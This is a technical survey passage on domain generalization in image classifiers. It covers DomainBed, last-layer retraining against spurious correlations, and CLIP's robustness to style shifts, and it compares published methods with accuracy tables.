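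On all DomainBed datasets except the digits, every method, including ordinary training, used randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images, some of them in greyscale. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe this kind of augmentation as a way of removing features, since it makes predictions less sensitive to whatever the trainer alters. The baseline therefore already builds in some knowledge about style, and the comparison measures what a specialised method adds to these random style interventions.

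Many of the shifts are not the kind that the specialised methods address. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the relation between image and label changes only in the coloured digits, while in the other datasets mainly the images change. A sketch lacks the texture and colour of a photograph, but this does not mean that texture was spuriously correlated with the label in the photographs. The researchers also question whether anyone should expect a network to recognise cartoons after training only on photographs. In practice, a developer could collect and label a few cartoons. They suggest medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as more realistic tests.

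A smaller objection is that DomainBed's exact figures are harder to check. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) reports that the published code and random seeds did not reproduce the published results, because they generated different settings from those originally tried. This does not show that another set of random settings would change the ranking.

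### Refitting the last layer

A classifier can fail after a style shift because its features don't capture the content, or because its last layer gives too much weight to style. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the last layer is often the cause.

Networks were trained on versions of the Waterbirds dataset that varied in how many images had a background matching the bird (95% in the standard version), then tested on normal pictures and on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives percentage accuracy on the lowest-scoring combination of label and style.

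| Training images whose background matches the bird | Normal test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background could recognise almost all the birds once the background was removed. It had learned features of the birds but gave more weight to the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore keep the trained network and replace only its last layer:

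1. They train a network the ordinary way on all the training data.
2. They discard the last layer and compute the remaining network's features for a small held-out set.
3. From this set, they draw a balanced sample in which every combination of label and style is equally common.
4. They fit a logistic regression to the features, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
5. They repeat this on ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

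In the balanced sample, the background alone does not predict the type of bird, so the new layer is less likely to use it. The next table compares the percentage accuracy of this procedure with that of group DRO, which retrains the whole network with more weight on the combinations of label and style that have the highest loss.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst combination | Waterbirds, average | Hair colour, worst combination | Hair colour, average |
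|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| Ordinary training, last layer refitted | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Refitting matched group DRO with a small fraction of the computation, since only one layer needs training. In the CelebA hair-colour task, *Invariance Pair Guidance* raised worst-case accuracy to 74.7% with its edited pairs, while refitting reached 88.3%. But refitting needs held-out images that break the correlation, such as photographs of blond men, and someone has to label their style. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly all competing methods already use such images to choose their settings, so anyone who has them should also train on them.

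Refitting cannot help if the features lack the content. The researchers tested this with pictures that combined an easy cue, a handwritten 0 or 1, with a harder one, a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit's correlation with the label in training was 95% or 99%, refitting came close to the accuracy of a network trained without the digit, but it recovered the harder cue much less well when the digit predicted the label perfectly.

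Refitting only the last layer could not replace full training on new textures. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape rather than texture in 21.4% of images where the two conflicted. Refitting its last layer on Stylized ImageNet raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on Stylized ImageNet raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with refitting and to 60.3% with full training.

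### What refitting implies for other methods

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested whether group DRO and similar methods learn better features than ordinary training by refitting each model's last layer on the same balanced data. On Waterbirds, worst-case accuracy before refitting was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After refitting, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Across their image and text datasets, no such method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after refitting. Group DRO's benefit came mostly from better weights in the last layer.

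This casts doubt on claims that a method improved the representation when the only evidence is higher accuracy after a shift. The conditional variance penalty may also work partly through the last layer. In the experiment on men and women, it reduced the error even when applied only to a logistic regression over fixed features. Comparing penalised and ordinary networks after refitting the last layer of both would show whether the penalty also improves the features.

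Pretraining had a much larger effect on the features than the training method. Fitting only the last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet gave 88.2% worst-case accuracy on Waterbirds, and training the whole network on Waterbirds first raised this to 92.9%. A larger network pretrained on 22,000 classes reached 94.0% without that step and 94.3% with it. Those classes include many of the birds in the dataset, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features.

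Refitting a classifier's last layer protects only against the styles that the trainer balanced. For example, a layer refitted on data with balanced backgrounds can still rely on image quality if the features record it. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found on medical data that refitting can improve worst-case accuracy but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. Methods that remove style from the features could still help here if they remove styles that nobody has labelled.

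### Shifts from practice

WILDS is a collection of datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that arise in practice. One contains satellite images of 62 types of buildings and land use. The training images date from before 2016, the test images are more recent, and the score is the lowest accuracy among five world regions.

When Izmailov and colleagues published their study, the two best scores on the WILDS leaderboard for this task were 47.6% and 35.5%. They reached 50.6% with ordinary training, a newer pretrained network and a refitted last layer, although the classifier was still wrong on about half of the images in the worst region. Part of the gain may come from the refitting data, which were as recent as the test images and which most methods use only to choose settings.

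The satellite images also show how hard it is to separate content from style outside controlled experiments. A school in one region may be built differently from a school in another, so the region affects the object itself as well as how it looks in the image. Augmentations that help on other datasets can also do harm. Training on blends of two images improved the features on Waterbirds and in the hair-colour task, but on satellite images it lowered post-refitting accuracy from 42% to 30%. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that blending makes such detailed images too hard to learn from.

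The researchers also tested refitting on the detection of collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Most of the positive images show a drain that doctors had inserted as treatment, which a network could use as a shortcut. Refitting often brought little improvement, so it does not always help even when the data has a known spurious correlation. The researchers conclude that the network may already weight its features correctly.

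### Whether web-scale models have already seen the styles

CLIP is a widely used model with an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP recognises drawings and paintings far better than networks trained on ImageNet. This could be because it has learned to separate content from style, or because its training data include many drawings and paintings.

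*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested a related explanation by retraining CLIP without the training images that closely resembled the test images. Accuracy did not fall significantly, so this similarity could not explain CLIP's generalization performance.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images in that experiment's reduced dataset, more than ten million, were still drawings, paintings or similar renditions. To remove the whole style, they labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to recognise photographs and renditions, and ran the classifiers on about 200 million images. With strict thresholds, this gave 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions.

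They then trained small CLIP models from scratch on datasets of 57 million images each. The table gives average accuracy in percent on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind.

| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs stayed about the same. All three datasets were the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference. The relative loss was also similar for datasets between 4 and 57 million images, which suggests that collecting more photographs would not eliminate it.

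CLIP did learn something from photographs that carries over to renditions, since 17.8% is far above chance. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. But most of CLIP's apparent robustness to this style came from seeing it in training. The study covers only one broad difference in style, and the largest public CLIP models train on far more data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for other styles and sizes, but they did not test this.

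### Adding specialised methods to CLIP

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, asked whether newer methods add anything to CLIP's pretraining. Using five of the DomainBed datasets, they measured how similar each image's embedding was to that of its correct label before any further training. They called images with high similarity well aligned, and tested the methods separately on well-aligned and poorly aligned images.

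MIRO keeps a network's features close to the pretrained ones, weight averaging combines the weights from many points in training, and CLIPood keeps both weights and outputs close to the pretrained model. CORAL is the only method in the comparison that is designed to find features shared by all environments. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
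|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| Ordinary training | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training that includes the test environment | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

DomainBed's main finding, that no method clearly beats ordinary training, does not hold for CLIP, where CLIPood beats ordinary training by almost 13 points. But the successful methods work mainly by preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining. CORAL, which is designed to learn invariant features, did slightly worse than ordinary training.

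Ordinary training is a surprisingly weak baseline. It lowered CLIP's accuracy by six points, leaving it only 1.7 points above the 63.8% that DomainBed's ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 averaged on the same five datasets. Further training may have destroyed useful features, but the settings may also have been poor, since Teterwak and colleagues used those recommended by each method's developers and did not search for better ones. A gentler version of ordinary training might have narrowed the gap.

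On poorly aligned images, even the best methods were almost 19 points behind a model that had trained on the test environment. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit pretrained features and learn few new ones that generalise. Poor alignment does not always reflect style, since in most of the datasets, objects in poorly aligned pictures tended to be smaller and the surrounding scene often dominated. The alignment score also partly measures whether CLIP already recognises an image, so it predicts accuracy well without explaining why some images are harder.

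The researchers also found that having a similar image in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly. This is consistent with the experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who removed an entire style from the training data and retrained the model. A model can learn to recognise drawings from millions of them, even though one similar picture may contribute little if its caption is uninformative.

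### Style in CLIP and DINOv2

Large pretrained models differ in how much style they retain. In *StyleDecoupler*, Jia, Zhang and Zhou (2026) claim that CLIP encodes both content and style, while DINOv2 suppresses style. DINOv2 is trained on images alone to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture. The claim about DINOv2 fits the finding by Ramos and colleagues that encoders trained on heavily altered copies were least affected by traces of the camera and file format.

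Jia and colleagues tested the claim on artworks. For each work, they searched a collection for others in the same style. On WikiArt, the closest match had the same style for 58.4% of works with CLIP and 40.0% with DINOv2. On a new collection of 280,000 artworks, the figures were 66.8% and 36.4%.

Their method uses DINOv2 as a guide to the content and removes that content from CLIP's representation. It first trains DINOv2 to produce vectors comparable to CLIP's. It then combines each model's image vector with CLIP's embedding of a written description, of the style for CLIP and of the content for DINOv2. If $s$ is the resulting style vector and $c$ the content vector, the method computes

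$$s - \alpha\, \frac{s \cdot c}{\|c\|^2}\, c, \qquad \alpha = \max\big(0,\ 1 - \mathrm{sim}(s, c)\big)$$

and scales the result to length 1. With $\alpha = 1$, this would remove everything in the direction of $c$. But if the two vectors have a similarity of 0.5, $\alpha$ is also 0.5, and the similarity falls only to 0.28. Jia and colleagues leave this remainder on purpose because some styles go together with certain subjects. The method raised the share of correct matches to 63.6% on WikiArt and 70.3% on the new collection.

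DINOv2 still found the right style for more than a third of the works, which suggests that it weakens style information without removing it. But style and subject are correlated in art, so some matches may rest on content. Part of CLIP's advantage may come from captions that name artists and movements. Jia and colleagues tested how well a model represents style, not whether a classifier built on DINOv2 withstands a change of style.

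### Few-shot learning with style-invariant features

In *Cross-domain Few-shot Classification via Invariant-content Feature Reconstruction*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) add style-invariant features to pretrained models for few-shot learning, again with new classes from an unfamiliar environment. They argue that the usual approach, a simple transformation of the pretrained features, misses details that distinguish the new classes. Their method, IFR, makes copies of the labelled examples with the same content but a different style. An attention module, which learns how much weight to give each feature, then picks out detailed features that stay the same across the copies. The classifier uses these together with the general pretrained features.

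On Meta-Dataset, a standard collection of few-shot tasks, IFR raised average accuracy in unseen environments by 1.6% in one setting and 6.5% in another. The gain comes from combining detailed and general features, so it does not show that style-invariant features would be enough by themselves.

*Free Lunch to Meet the Gap* (2025) constructs intermediate environments between the training data and the new data, analyses them in terms of style and content, and uses them to guide how the features adapt. It reports large improvements over earlier methods on eight datasets.

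Both results come from the methods' own developers. Few-shot learning is also an easier problem than an unannounced shift, because the classifier receives labelled examples from the new environment before the test. A hospital that changes its scanner could collect such examples, but a classifier already in use may have to process the new images before anyone has labelled them.
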